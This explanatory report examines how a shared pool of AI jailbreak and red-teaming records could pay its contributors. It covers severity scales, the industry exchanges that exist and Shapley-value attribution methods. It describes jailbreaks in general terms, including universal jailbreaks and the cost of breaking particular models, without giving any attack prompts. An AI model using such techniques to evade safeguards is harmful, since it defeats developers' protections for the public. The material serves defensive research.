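# Paying for Contributions to a Shared Pool of AI Safety Data

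## What is a shared pool of safety data, and who would be paid?

A shared pool of AI safety data is a collection of examples of AI systems going wrong. Several organisations contribute to it, and several use it to train or test their models. A typical example is a conversation in which a language model gave help its developer wanted it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Finding such examples takes work, and they can help other companies because the same trick may work on several models. The largest American developers have exchanged some of this material since 2025, but the public documents on their exchange don't mention payment.

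If developers wanted to pay, they would need a rule for dividing the money. Much of the research on such rules relies on data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data influenced a model or one of its outputs. That research mostly concerns data markets and ordinary machine-learning datasets, so applying it to jailbreaks and red-teaming results is an extrapolation.

### How developers find failures

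A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. In safety training, which comes later, the developer trains the model further on examples of how it should respond, so that it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent but still helps a chemistry student. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets around this training or other safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes access controls, offline monitoring and safety classifiers among these other safeguards. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that monitors for dangerous uses and blocks them.

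Some jailbreaks unlock a single minor behaviour, while a "universal" jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks are not especially scarce. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

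Red-teaming is the deliberate search for failures like these. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war-gaming, where a red team planned as the enemy would, through cybersecurity to AI development. The testing company Gray Swan publishes its results on each new model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and 19 public competitions that supply attacks for its tests.

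### What a record contains

Each record in a pool would typically hold the prompt or the whole transcript, the model's response, a harm category, a severity rating and the behaviour the developer wanted instead. Public red-teaming datasets vary in how much of this they include. Among the four that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, AdvBench consists of 500 adversarial strings, HarmBench of about 2,400 test cases, BeaverTails of 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, and HH-RLHF of about 38,000 comparisons in which people judged a model's outputs. The datasets also define harm differently. AdvBench counts an output as harmful if it breaks the model's own safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. An operator merging such datasets would first have to choose one definition, which would determine which records could qualify for payment.

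A failure case is an underlying fault, one way in which a model or its safeguards go wrong, and it may be documented by ten records or ten thousand. The number of records is a poor guide to the effort behind them. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. The smallest holds 40 prompts written by hand, while the largest holds 21.5 million that a program generated from survey responses. Another, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 test cases. In addition, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones. Labs' private collections may look different, but anyone who contributes to a pool can multiply records in the same ways with little effort.

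Severity ratings look like a better guide to worth than record counts, and the industry has begun to standardise them. In July 2026 Anthropic put out a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
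- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort separates the technique from a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar shared rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

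Such a scale helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it would work badly as a price list because of the fourth axis, discoverability. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero on this axis, while one that is already public gets the top score. That makes sense for measuring danger, but a pool that paid by the same score would pay less for the findings that cost the most to produce. Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

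### What labs do with records

Labs can use a record in three main ways, and each needs a different part of it. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), the lab mainly needs the desired behaviour, because it pairs the harmful prompt with a good response and adjusts the model to make that response more likely. To train a classifier, the lab needs the prompt or response with a label, harmful or harmless. To evaluate a model, the lab runs the prompt and scores the model's response, so it needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure.

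A handful of records may help most when used for classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But a classifier also has to let legitimate work through. Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" around dangerous cyber requests for its Claude Fable 5 model, accepting that the classifiers would block harmless requests more often. Records of harmless requests that look dangerous could help narrow that margin, but a pool that paid only for successful attacks would attract none of them.

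Evaluation conflicts with the other two uses. Once a lab has trained on a test item, a good score on that item is no longer good evidence of how the model handles attacks it has not seen. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Of the 144 open datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed, they classed 112 as meant for evaluation only and found just six made up of good interactions written for training. The same record can be worth a lot to a lab that holds it back as a test and quite a different amount to a lab that trains on it, so a payment rule has to specify which value it measures.

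### The exchanges that exist

The closest thing to a shared pool today is run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are large AI developers. In March 2025, all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, such as would-be attackers and their methods; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

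A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material in these categories, including "jailbreak repositories". The Forum has not published how large those repositories are, who supplied them or how much any lab has used them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for usage figures.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies taking part as of May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. The Forum said in February 2026 that it meant to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. Its May brief still described that as future work, and its *Publications*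 list showed no newer announcement on the subject as of September.

The May brief also restricts how recipients may use shared information. It lists nine categories of use, all for safety or security, including evaluations, safeguards, threat detection and safety research. Under model development, it allows labs to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning "to address known safety gaps". Here, synthetic data would be new examples that a model writes using the shared jailbreak as a pattern. The brief does not mention fine-tuning on the shared records themselves. This adds a step to paying contributors by influence, because their records may never enter the training data. A lab might receive ten transcripts, generate 50,000 variations and train on those. An attribution method would then have to credit the variations and trace that credit back to the ten transcripts.

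Members pay the Forum rather than being paid by it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require them to commit to helping fund its safety work for at least three years. There is no public indication that members who contribute more data pay less, or that the agreement obliges them to contribute any.

A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a draft. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology organisations that Nvidia launched, proposed it on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify those affected, look for recurring causes, and where appropriate publish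 reusable tests and detection rules. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 organisations backed the plan. Techzine reported that the alliance has since moved to the Linux Foundation as a neutral host.

SAFE would require members to share information about incidents, whereas a market would pay them for it. Members would have to share it within fixed times, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Linux Foundation's account of the proposal includes no payment for reports. A deadline can get members to report incidents that have already happened to them, but it gives nobody a reason to look for failures that have not happened yet.

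The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2026 attracted much more press attention than either scheme, but they concern a possible self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's planned name and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal started the discussion, wrote that most of the funding should come from industry, to hire technical staff and buy computing power for tests, according to The Straits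 Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could one day run a shared pool of safety data, but the published plans do not include one.

None of these existing or planned exchanges is known to pay its contributors. The closest proposal is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suggestion of an independent clearinghouse. It would take in jailbreaks from outside researchers, grade them, alert every affected lab, host shared datasets for training classifiers, and pay bounties funded by the labs.

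### Why payment might matter

Some contributions to a pool are cheap to produce and others are very expensive. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four frontier models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A pool could fill up quickly with these cheap jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that defeat the strongest safeguards, or that expose a danger nobody had thought to test for, cost far more to find, and the search may turn up nothing.

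Once somebody has found a failure, though, copying the record costs almost nothing, and every lab that receives it can use it at the same time. Economists have long known that goods like this tend to be underproduced. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure costs $50,000 to find and that the record saves each of six labs $20,000 in harm and repairs. The group would save $120,000 and come out $70,000 ahead, but no single lab would spend $50,000 to save $20,000. Each does better by waiting for another lab to find the failure and getting the same protection free. If the other five each paid the finder $6,000, the finder would break even and each of the others would still be $14,000 ahead.

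The Forum's members already share without being paid, but they may only be passing on what they would have found anyway, so this may not be evidence against this worry. Every developer red-teams its own models before release. By the time it finds a jailbreak, it has already spent the money, and sharing the result takes some staff time and perhaps gives up a small competitive edge. Payment would matter most for searches that a lab would not otherwise make. The public record does not show how many such searches the current arrangement prompts, if any.

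Other obstacles would remain even with good pay. The Forum's May brief warns that sharing becomes less valuable when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Payment could make up for a lost competitive advantage, but it would help much less if a company's lawyers worry that a written record of a known flaw will be used in a lawsuit.

Unlike the labs, independent researchers have no model of their own to protect, so they gain little from seeing everyone else's jailbreaks in return for sharing theirs. The existing programmes for reporting jailbreaks are also poorly suited to a shared pool. OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second affected lab.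 Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks expressly allows this but pays nothing.

### Three roles and a worked example

A pool that paid contributors would involve three roles. A contributor supplies records. A user lab trains or tests its models with them. An operator runs the pool, decides how to measure the records' value and calculates the payments. One company can be both a contributor and a user lab, as each of the six Forum members may be now. It would then benefit from high prices for the records it supplies and low prices for the ones it uses. The Forum is the closest to an operator, but it has no payments to calculate.

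An invented pool with 10,000 records, three contributors and $100 to pay out makes the payment rules easier to compare. Contributor A supplies 9,000 records of a common jailbreak family, a set of attacks that are all variations on one trick. B supplies 990 records of the same family. C supplies 10 records of a rare and severe failure that nobody else has found.

Covering the common family is worth 60 to the user labs, and covering the rare failure is worth 40. Either A's records or B's are enough to cover the common family, so A alone is worth 60, B alone is worth 60, and the two together are still worth 60. A few good examples can sometimes block a whole class of attacks, though assuming that the second set of records adds nothing exaggerates this. C alone is worth 40, and C with either A or B is worth 100. A rule like this, which gives a worth to every possible combination of contributors,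 is called a value function. This example assumes one, but in practice the operator would have to estimate it, and it would probably differ between labs. A jailbreak that works on Grok but not on Claude is worth more to SpaceXAI than to Anthropic.

The simplest way to divide the $100 is by counting records, at one cent each.

| Contributor | Records | What they document | Payment per record count |
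|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | Common jailbreak family | $90.00 |
| B | 990 | The same family | $9.90 |
| C | 10 | Rare, severe failure | $0.10 |

C provides 40 per cent of the pool's value but receives 0.1 per cent of the money. To earn $40 under this rule, C would have to submit 6,660 records of its failure, when ten are enough. A receives about nine times as much as B, although both cover the same thing equally well.

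An operator might try to fix this by giving severe records more weight. For C to receive $40, each of its records would have to count as much as 666 ordinary ones. That weight is right only if A and B together submit 9,990 records. If A doubled its submission to 18,000 records, adding nothing the labs could use, C's payment would drop to about $26 with the same weight, and A's would rise from about $54 to about $70.

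## How does the Shapley value divide the worth of a pool?

An alternative to counting records is to pay each contributor for what its data adds, but that amount depends on what the pool already holds. A's 9,000 records add 60 to an empty pool and nothing to a pool that already has B's. The Shapley value is the average amount a contributor's data adds, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

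The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 for game theory, where the contributors are players and any group of them can earn something together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) pictured the players lining up at random, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the amount it adds, on average, to what the players ahead of it can earn together.

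### The calculation

Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

So A and B get $30 each and C gets $40, instead of the 10 cents C got when the operator paid by number of records. A gets the same amount as B even though it contributed 8,010 more records.

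For any number of contributors n, the Shapley value of contributor i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all contributors, and S is any group without i, including the empty group. The value function v gives the worth of a model trained on a group's data, so the term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can join in |S|! different orders (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1), the contributors after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

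The sum for A has four terms. A joins first in a third of the orders and adds 60, which gives 20. It joins after C alone in a sixth of them and again adds 60, which gives 10. In the other two cases B has already joined and A adds nothing, so the total is 30.

The number of groups doubles with each new contributor and exceeds a million with 20 contributors. An exact calculation would need a trained model for each group, so in practice an operator would have to estimate the Shapley value.

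### The four axioms

Plenty of other rules would also divide up $100. The case for this one is that no other rule meets a certain set of conditions, or axioms. The 1953 paper had three, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, but writers on data valuation usually split the first in two and give four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N), the worth of the whole pool. Nothing is left over, and the operator never owes more than the pool is worth. If the worth comes in another unit, such as the percentage of attacks blocked, the operator can turn each contributor's share of it into dollars.
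- Symmetry: two contributors get the same pay if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. A can't ask for more than B because it is a bigger company or sent a bigger file.
- Null player: a contributor that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. This would apply to someone who submits only jailbreaks that no longer work on any model. It would not apply to someone who copies A's records, since the copies would be worth 60 if nobody else had joined.
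- Additivity: if the worth of the pool is a sum of separate worths, the payments are sums too. Six labs could each value the pool for their own models and pay separately, and every contributor would end up with the same total as from one joint calculation.

In the example, these conditions determine the answer. The pool's worth has two parts, 60 for covering the common family and 40 for covering the rare failure. C adds nothing to the first part, so it gets none of the 60. A and B are interchangeable there, so they must get equal amounts that add up to 60, which is 30 each. A and B add nothing to the second part, so C gets the full 40. Additivity then lets the operator add each contributor's amounts from the two parts.

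The general proof works in much the same way. It breaks any value function down into a sum of simple ones, in which a pool is worth a certain amount if it includes every member of some fixed group, and nothing otherwise. The three axioms other than additivity leave only one way to pay in each simple case. The proof relies heavily on additivity to combine these payments, though additivity is closer to a bookkeeping rule than to anything most contributors would mean by fairness.

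### Joining first and joining last

A simpler rule, leave-one-out, pays each contributor the worth the full pool would lose without it, v(N) − v(N \ {i}). Without A the pool is still worth 100, so A gets nothing, and the same is true of B. Without C it is worth 60, so C gets $40, and the operator pays out only $40 of the $100.

Leave-one-out treats every contributor as if they had joined last, so it pays nothing for overlapping data. When A joins, B has already covered the common family, and the same is true for B when A is already in the pool. Yet if both left, the labs would lose 60.

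Shapley's 1967 paper has a similar case. One trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for $1. Under competition, right gloves would fetch nothing because there is one too many. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67 cents. Shapley attributed this to bargaining power, since owners of the more plentiful glove could agree to keep some off the market. A and B could likewise threaten to withhold their data. It's debatable whether a safety pool should reward that bargaining power, but if it pays nothing for overlap, neither A nor B has a financial reason to stay.

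The opposite mistake is to pay each contributor what their data is worth alone, as if each had joined first. A and B would get 60 each and C would get 40, a total of 160. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports a measured case with three data sources. The first had 400 data points, the second had 300 that no other source had, and the third had 250 that were all in the first source too. The third source was worth slightly more alone than the second (0.1346 against 0.1306), but its Shapley value was lower (0.042 against 0.049). The Shapley value therefore ranks the two correctly, though the gap is small given that the third source added no new data.

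Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) point out in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* that leave-one-out pays less than the Shapley value when contributors' data overlap and more when they complement each other. Suppose one contributor supplies attacks, another supplies harmless requests that look like attacks, and a lab needs both to train a usable classifier. Together the two datasets are worth $100, but separately they are worth nothing. Removing either one loses the full $100, so leave-one-out would pay each contributor $100, for a total of $200, twice what the pool is worth. The Shapley value gives each $50.

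### Other weightings

The Shapley value and leave-one-out are both weighted averages of marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight they put on groups of each size. Rules of this kind, called semivalues, all meet the symmetry, null-player and additivity axioms, but only the Shapley value also meets efficiency.

Two other semivalues are common in research on data. The Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia adapted from older work in game theory in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), gives every group the same weight. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) introduced a value of the same name with two adjustable settings, which the paper mostly uses to favour small groups. Both pairs of researchers wanted values that hold up better when measurements of model performance are noisy, and gave up efficiency to get them.

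Here is what each rule pays in the three-contributor example, with Beta Shapley at the settings (2, 1):

| Rule | Weight on groups of 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Beta Shapley (2, 1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

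C gets 40 under every rule because each rule averages what a contributor adds, and C adds 40 to every group. The rules differ only in how they treat overlap. Beta Shapley gives A and B more because it puts more weight on cases where few others have joined.

The Banzhaf payments add up to $100 only by coincidence. If a fourth contributor, D, also covered the common family, the Shapley value would give A, B and D $20 each. The Banzhaf value would give them $15 each, since A adds value to only two of the eight possible groups of the other contributors, and the same is true of B and D. With C's $40, the payments would total $85, leaving $15 unspent.

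Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning. Someone looking for bad training data only needs a ranking, and multiplying every value by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. That is reasonable for cleaning data, but an operator with a fixed budget needs the payments to add up to that budget. The operator could scale them to fit, but the payments would then lose additivity, and C's pay would depend on how many others had sent in the common family. If payments were scaled to total $100, C would receive about $33 under Beta Shapley in the original pool and about $47 under the Banzhaf value in the pool with D, although it adds 40 in both.

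### From games to training data

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data and called the result Data Shapley. The players are sources of data, and the value of a group is the score of a model trained on that group's data and tested on separate examples.

Their first experiment used three small datasets with wrong labels on 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothes. When they checked the examples in order of Data Shapley value, lowest first, they found the wrong labels early. Checking in leave-one-out order was about as good as checking at random for two of the three models.

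They then valued patients in UK Biobank, a large British health study, as training data for predicting breast and skin cancer, with 1,000 patients for each disease. Removing the most valuable patients first made the predictions worse, while removing the least valuable improved them. They also trained a model to estimate the value of patients not yet in the data. Adding new patients in order of estimated value raised accuracy faster than adding them at random. An operator could use the same method to decide what kind of failure to ask contributors for next.

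In the experiment closest to a shared pool, Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 UK health centres, treating each centre as a single source. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, meaning that on average it made the model worse. They suspected that the centre's patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but Nottingham's patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. A pool could charge such a contributor money, which would discourage anyone from joining, or pay it nothing, in which case the other payments would add up to more than the pool is worth. Nottingham's records may also have been accurate, and a contributor of unusual failures could likewise get a negative value if the test consisted mostly of common ones.

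*What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) describes an experiment closer to safety data. The training set contained images of handwritten digits, some of which an attack program had altered to fool a classifier. The altered training images gained value as the share of altered images in the test rose, and they were worth more when the test used the same attack.

These results show that Data Shapley can distinguish useful data from harmful data in small models, but not that it sets good prices. Ghorbani and Zou wrote that they were not proposing to pay people exactly by these values. They also overstated their theoretical case. They listed only three conditions, leaving out efficiency, and stated that any rule that meets them must be the Shapley value up to a constant. Leave-one-out, which they rejected for failing the conditions, meets all three, as does every other semivalue. This follows from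 a later paper by Kwon and Zou (the same Zou). The Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

An operator deciding which contributors to keep can't tell from the Shapley payments alone how much the pool would lose without each one. If A, B and C each documented a different failure, worth 30, 30 and 40, the payments would be the same as in the original example. But dropping B would reduce the pool's worth to the labs by 30, whereas in the original example it would make no difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, built a similar pair of pools and proved that, without some assumption about the value function, Shapley values alone are no better than random guessing at telling which of two sets of data is worth more.

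### Valuing records or contributors

Data Shapley allows a source to be a single example or a whole collection, and in a pool this choice can greatly change what each contributor is paid. Suppose records of the common family are interchangeable, so only their number matters. If each record is a player, then by symmetry the 9,990 common records share $60 equally, at about 0.6 cents each. A's records total $54.05 and B's total $5.95, while C still gets $40. If each contributor is a player, A and B get $30 each and C gets $40. Both splits are correct Shapley values and add up to $100.

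Valuing records individually protects C, whereas counting them did not. Within the common family, though, it again amounts to paying by the record, so doubling A's submission would raise A's pay to $56.87 and cut B's to $3.13.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, nevertheless argue for adding up the values of single records, because when contributors are the players, one contributor's pay depends on how the others are grouped, and a company can often collect more by splitting itself in two. They add a fifth axiom, under which a group's value stays the same however the rest of the data is divided among owners, and prove that only the sum of the record values satisfies all five. But their version of symmetry compares only groups of equal size, so it doesn't apply to A and B, who do the same job with 9,000 and 990 records.

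The amount of data can matter even when contributors are the players. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of data owners grows, an owner's value approaches the product of three things: how much data it has, how far its data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect performance, and a factor that shrinks as more owners join. So C would gain from having different data but lose from having only ten records.

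The result assumes that performance changes smoothly with the overall mix of data. Ten records barely change the mix in a pool of 10,000, but in the three-contributor example they add 40 all at once. If safety training behaves more like the smooth model, C's $40 is too high.

### Is the result fair?

Shapley's 1967 paper calls this kind of split a "fair division", in contrast to competitive wages. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it more neutrally as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects. The axioms make the payments consistent with the value function, but people usually mean more than that by "fair".

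Moulin's *Fair Distribution*, a textbook chapter, illustrates four principles with an old story about four children who each have a claim to a flute. One child has far fewer toys than the others (need), one cleaned and repaired the flute (reward), one has a father who owns it (prior rights), and one plays it well (good use). The Shapley value fits best under reward, but it rewards results rather than effort, so C gets $40 whether it found its failure with a $2 guess or after $39 of work.

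That may be good enough for C, which receives exactly what it adds and so has a reason to search whenever the failure is worth more than the search costs. The incentive is worse when data overlaps. A and B could each spend $25 collecting their records and make a $5 profit, even though the second $25 is wasted.

Complementary data has the reverse problem. Suppose the attacks and harmless requests that are worth $100 together cost $60 and $10 to find. The group would gain $30 if both contributors took part. But each gets $50 under the Shapley value, so the one who finds attacks would lose $10 by taking part and would stay away.

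Much of the early work on data markets leaves out costs. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses a Shapley-style rule to divide revenue among sellers who already have their data, and leaves the cost of acquiring it to future work. This assumption fits a lab sharing what it found in routine red-teaming, but not a researcher deciding whether to start a search. The central problem in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) is how to get anyone to bear the cost of acquiring data.

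Contributors might not tell the truth if an operator asks what their data cost. In Fan and colleagues' model of a data market, sellers report their costs and the platform uses the reports to decide how much data to take from each. Both leave-one-out and Shapley payments give sellers a reason to misreport. Fan and colleagues favour paying each seller the reported cost plus a premium, calculated so that honesty is the seller's best strategy.

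The axioms also do not distinguish between a contributor who needs the money and one who would have shared anyway. Suppose A is a large lab that already gives its jailbreaks to other developers for free, and B is an independent researcher who will have to stop without funding. Since A and B add the same amount to every group, symmetry requires the operator to pay them $30 each.

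## Can contributions be measured in large language models?

Outside the three-contributor example, an operator would have to train and test models to find out what each group's data is worth. This is realistic for a handful of labs and a small model. For thousands of separate records and a frontier model, the operator would have to rely on estimates, and even the best estimates only partly match the results researchers get when they remove data and retrain.

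### Whole labs or single records

An exact Shapley calculation has to score every possible group of players, and there are far more groups when the players are single records than when they are labs. Six labs form 64 groups, counting the empty one. For 50 contributors, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, put the number at about a million billion. For 10,000 records, the number of groups has 3,011 digits.

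Suppose the six labs in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange wanted to value their records by how much those records improve a small safeguard classifier. The operator would fine-tune the same starting classifier on each of the 63 non-empty combinations of labs, test every version on the same held-out attacks and harmless requests, and put the scores into the Shapley formula. With ten random seeds, this would take 630 runs. One test in *LoRIF* (2026) took more than that, training 2,550 models on about a thousand passages of text.

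A developer is unlikely to repeat the safety training of a frontier model 63 times to calculate payments. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that even the less demanding kinds of removal test need hundreds of retrained models, so they are practical only for fairly small language models. Values calculated with a classifier would be exact only for that classifier. A record that helps a classifier recognise an attack may do little for a language model, which also has to learn how to answer.

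Valuing whole contributors can also be more reliable. Zahn and colleagues corrupted some of the data in small datasets. When the corruption was too subtle to detect in single examples, judging whole contributors improved the trained model 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging examples one by one.

### Sampling and proxy models

When there are too many contributors to calculate Shapley values exactly, the operator can draw joining orders at random. For each order, it starts with no pool data, adds the contributors one at a time, retrains after each addition and records how much the score changed. A contributor's average change over many orders is an estimate of its Shapley value. For 20 contributors and 200 orders, this takes at most 4,000 training runs, compared with about a million for the exact calculation.

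Sampling gets harder as the pool grows, because each contributor's value shrinks and the error has to shrink with it. Tamine and colleagues proved that the Shapley value of one dataset falls roughly in proportion to (log I)/I, where I is the number of contributors. That ratio is 0.046 for 100 contributors and 0.0009 for 10,000. To keep the error small compared with the value, the number of sampled orders has to grow faster than I²/(log I)², which is about 470 for 100 contributors and 1.2 million for 10,000. This is a worst-case bound, and sampling did better in their simulation.

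Their approximation for large pools needs no retraining, but it would be inaccurate for six labs, because its relative error falls only about as fast as 1/log I, where I is the number of contributors. Increasing the pool from six contributors to 3,500, the most in the simulation, would make the error only about 4.6 times smaller. The proof also assumes that contributors are drawn independently from one population, but labs that all start from the same public jailbreaks would not be independent.

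Another way to save money is to measure value on a much cheaper model, called a proxy. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a pricing system around this idea in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*. Their proxy was a logistic regression, a very simple classifier. They took 12 training examples each from public datasets of general instructions, maths problems and Python code, and split each dataset into four "sources". They compared several ways of ranking the sources, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

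The proxy's leave-one-out values had a correlation of 0.986 with the sources' usefulness. But Xu and colleagues defined usefulness by the same proxy, so, as they acknowledge, the correlation shows that the calculation is self-consistent, not that it works for a large language model. Even the top-ranked source for each task had a slightly negative value, meaning the proxy did better without it. To extrapolate to a larger model, they multiply every value by the same factor, which can't correct a wrong ranking.

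In this test, Shapley values had a correlation of −0.042 and influence scores had a correlation of −0.932, almost a perfect reversal. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tiny training set made the influence scores unreliable. The reversal may simply come from their formula, in which a negative influence score means that an example reduces the model's errors. Helpful data should therefore rank lowest unless the sign is flipped.

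The price depends mostly on volume. Xu and colleagues multiply a base price by the number of tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) and by 1 + β × score, where the score runs from 0 to 1 and β sets the premium for quality. Suppose all records in the three-contributor example are equally long, C gets the top score, and A and B get zero. With β = 1, C would receive 20 cents of the $100. For C to receive $40, β would have to be 665.

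### Estimating influence from gradients

Most attribution methods for large models avoid retraining. They start from a single training run and calculate how the result would have changed if the data had been slightly different. The basic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into modern machine learning in 2017.

It relies on two quantities from ordinary training. The loss is a number for how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient lists how the loss would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters. To find how much a record d influenced the model's response q to a new jailbreak, the operator would:

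1. compute the gradient of the loss on q;
2. compute the gradient of the loss on d;
3. adjust for curvature, because the same small push moves some parameters much further than others;
4. multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

In symbols,

$$\tau(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature. A positive score means that training on d made q more likely. The formula assumes that training has settled at a low point of the loss and that removing one record would barely move it.

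For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient has seven billion entries and H has 49 quintillion. The practical methods mostly differ in how they get around this:

- TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to a manageable length while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It also replaces H with a simpler approximation. It assumes that the model behaves almost like a linear one near its final parameters.
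- LoGra compresses the gradient before it exists in full. Within a layer, the gradient is built from the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs, and LoGra shrinks both before multiplying them. A square layer 3,584 units wide has 12.8 million weights, but with both parts cut to 64 numbers, only 4,096 are left to store. LoGra assumes that the discarded directions don't matter much, and it too approximates H.
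- In-Run Data Shapley works during training. At each update, it treats the records in use as the players and the change in test loss as the worth to divide. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes the shortcut as a Taylor expansion (an approximation from slopes at a single point) within a single backward pass, the step that computes gradients anyway. Adding up the shares gives a record's value for that particular run. The method assumes that each update is small, and it does not follow how an early record changes the effect of later ones.
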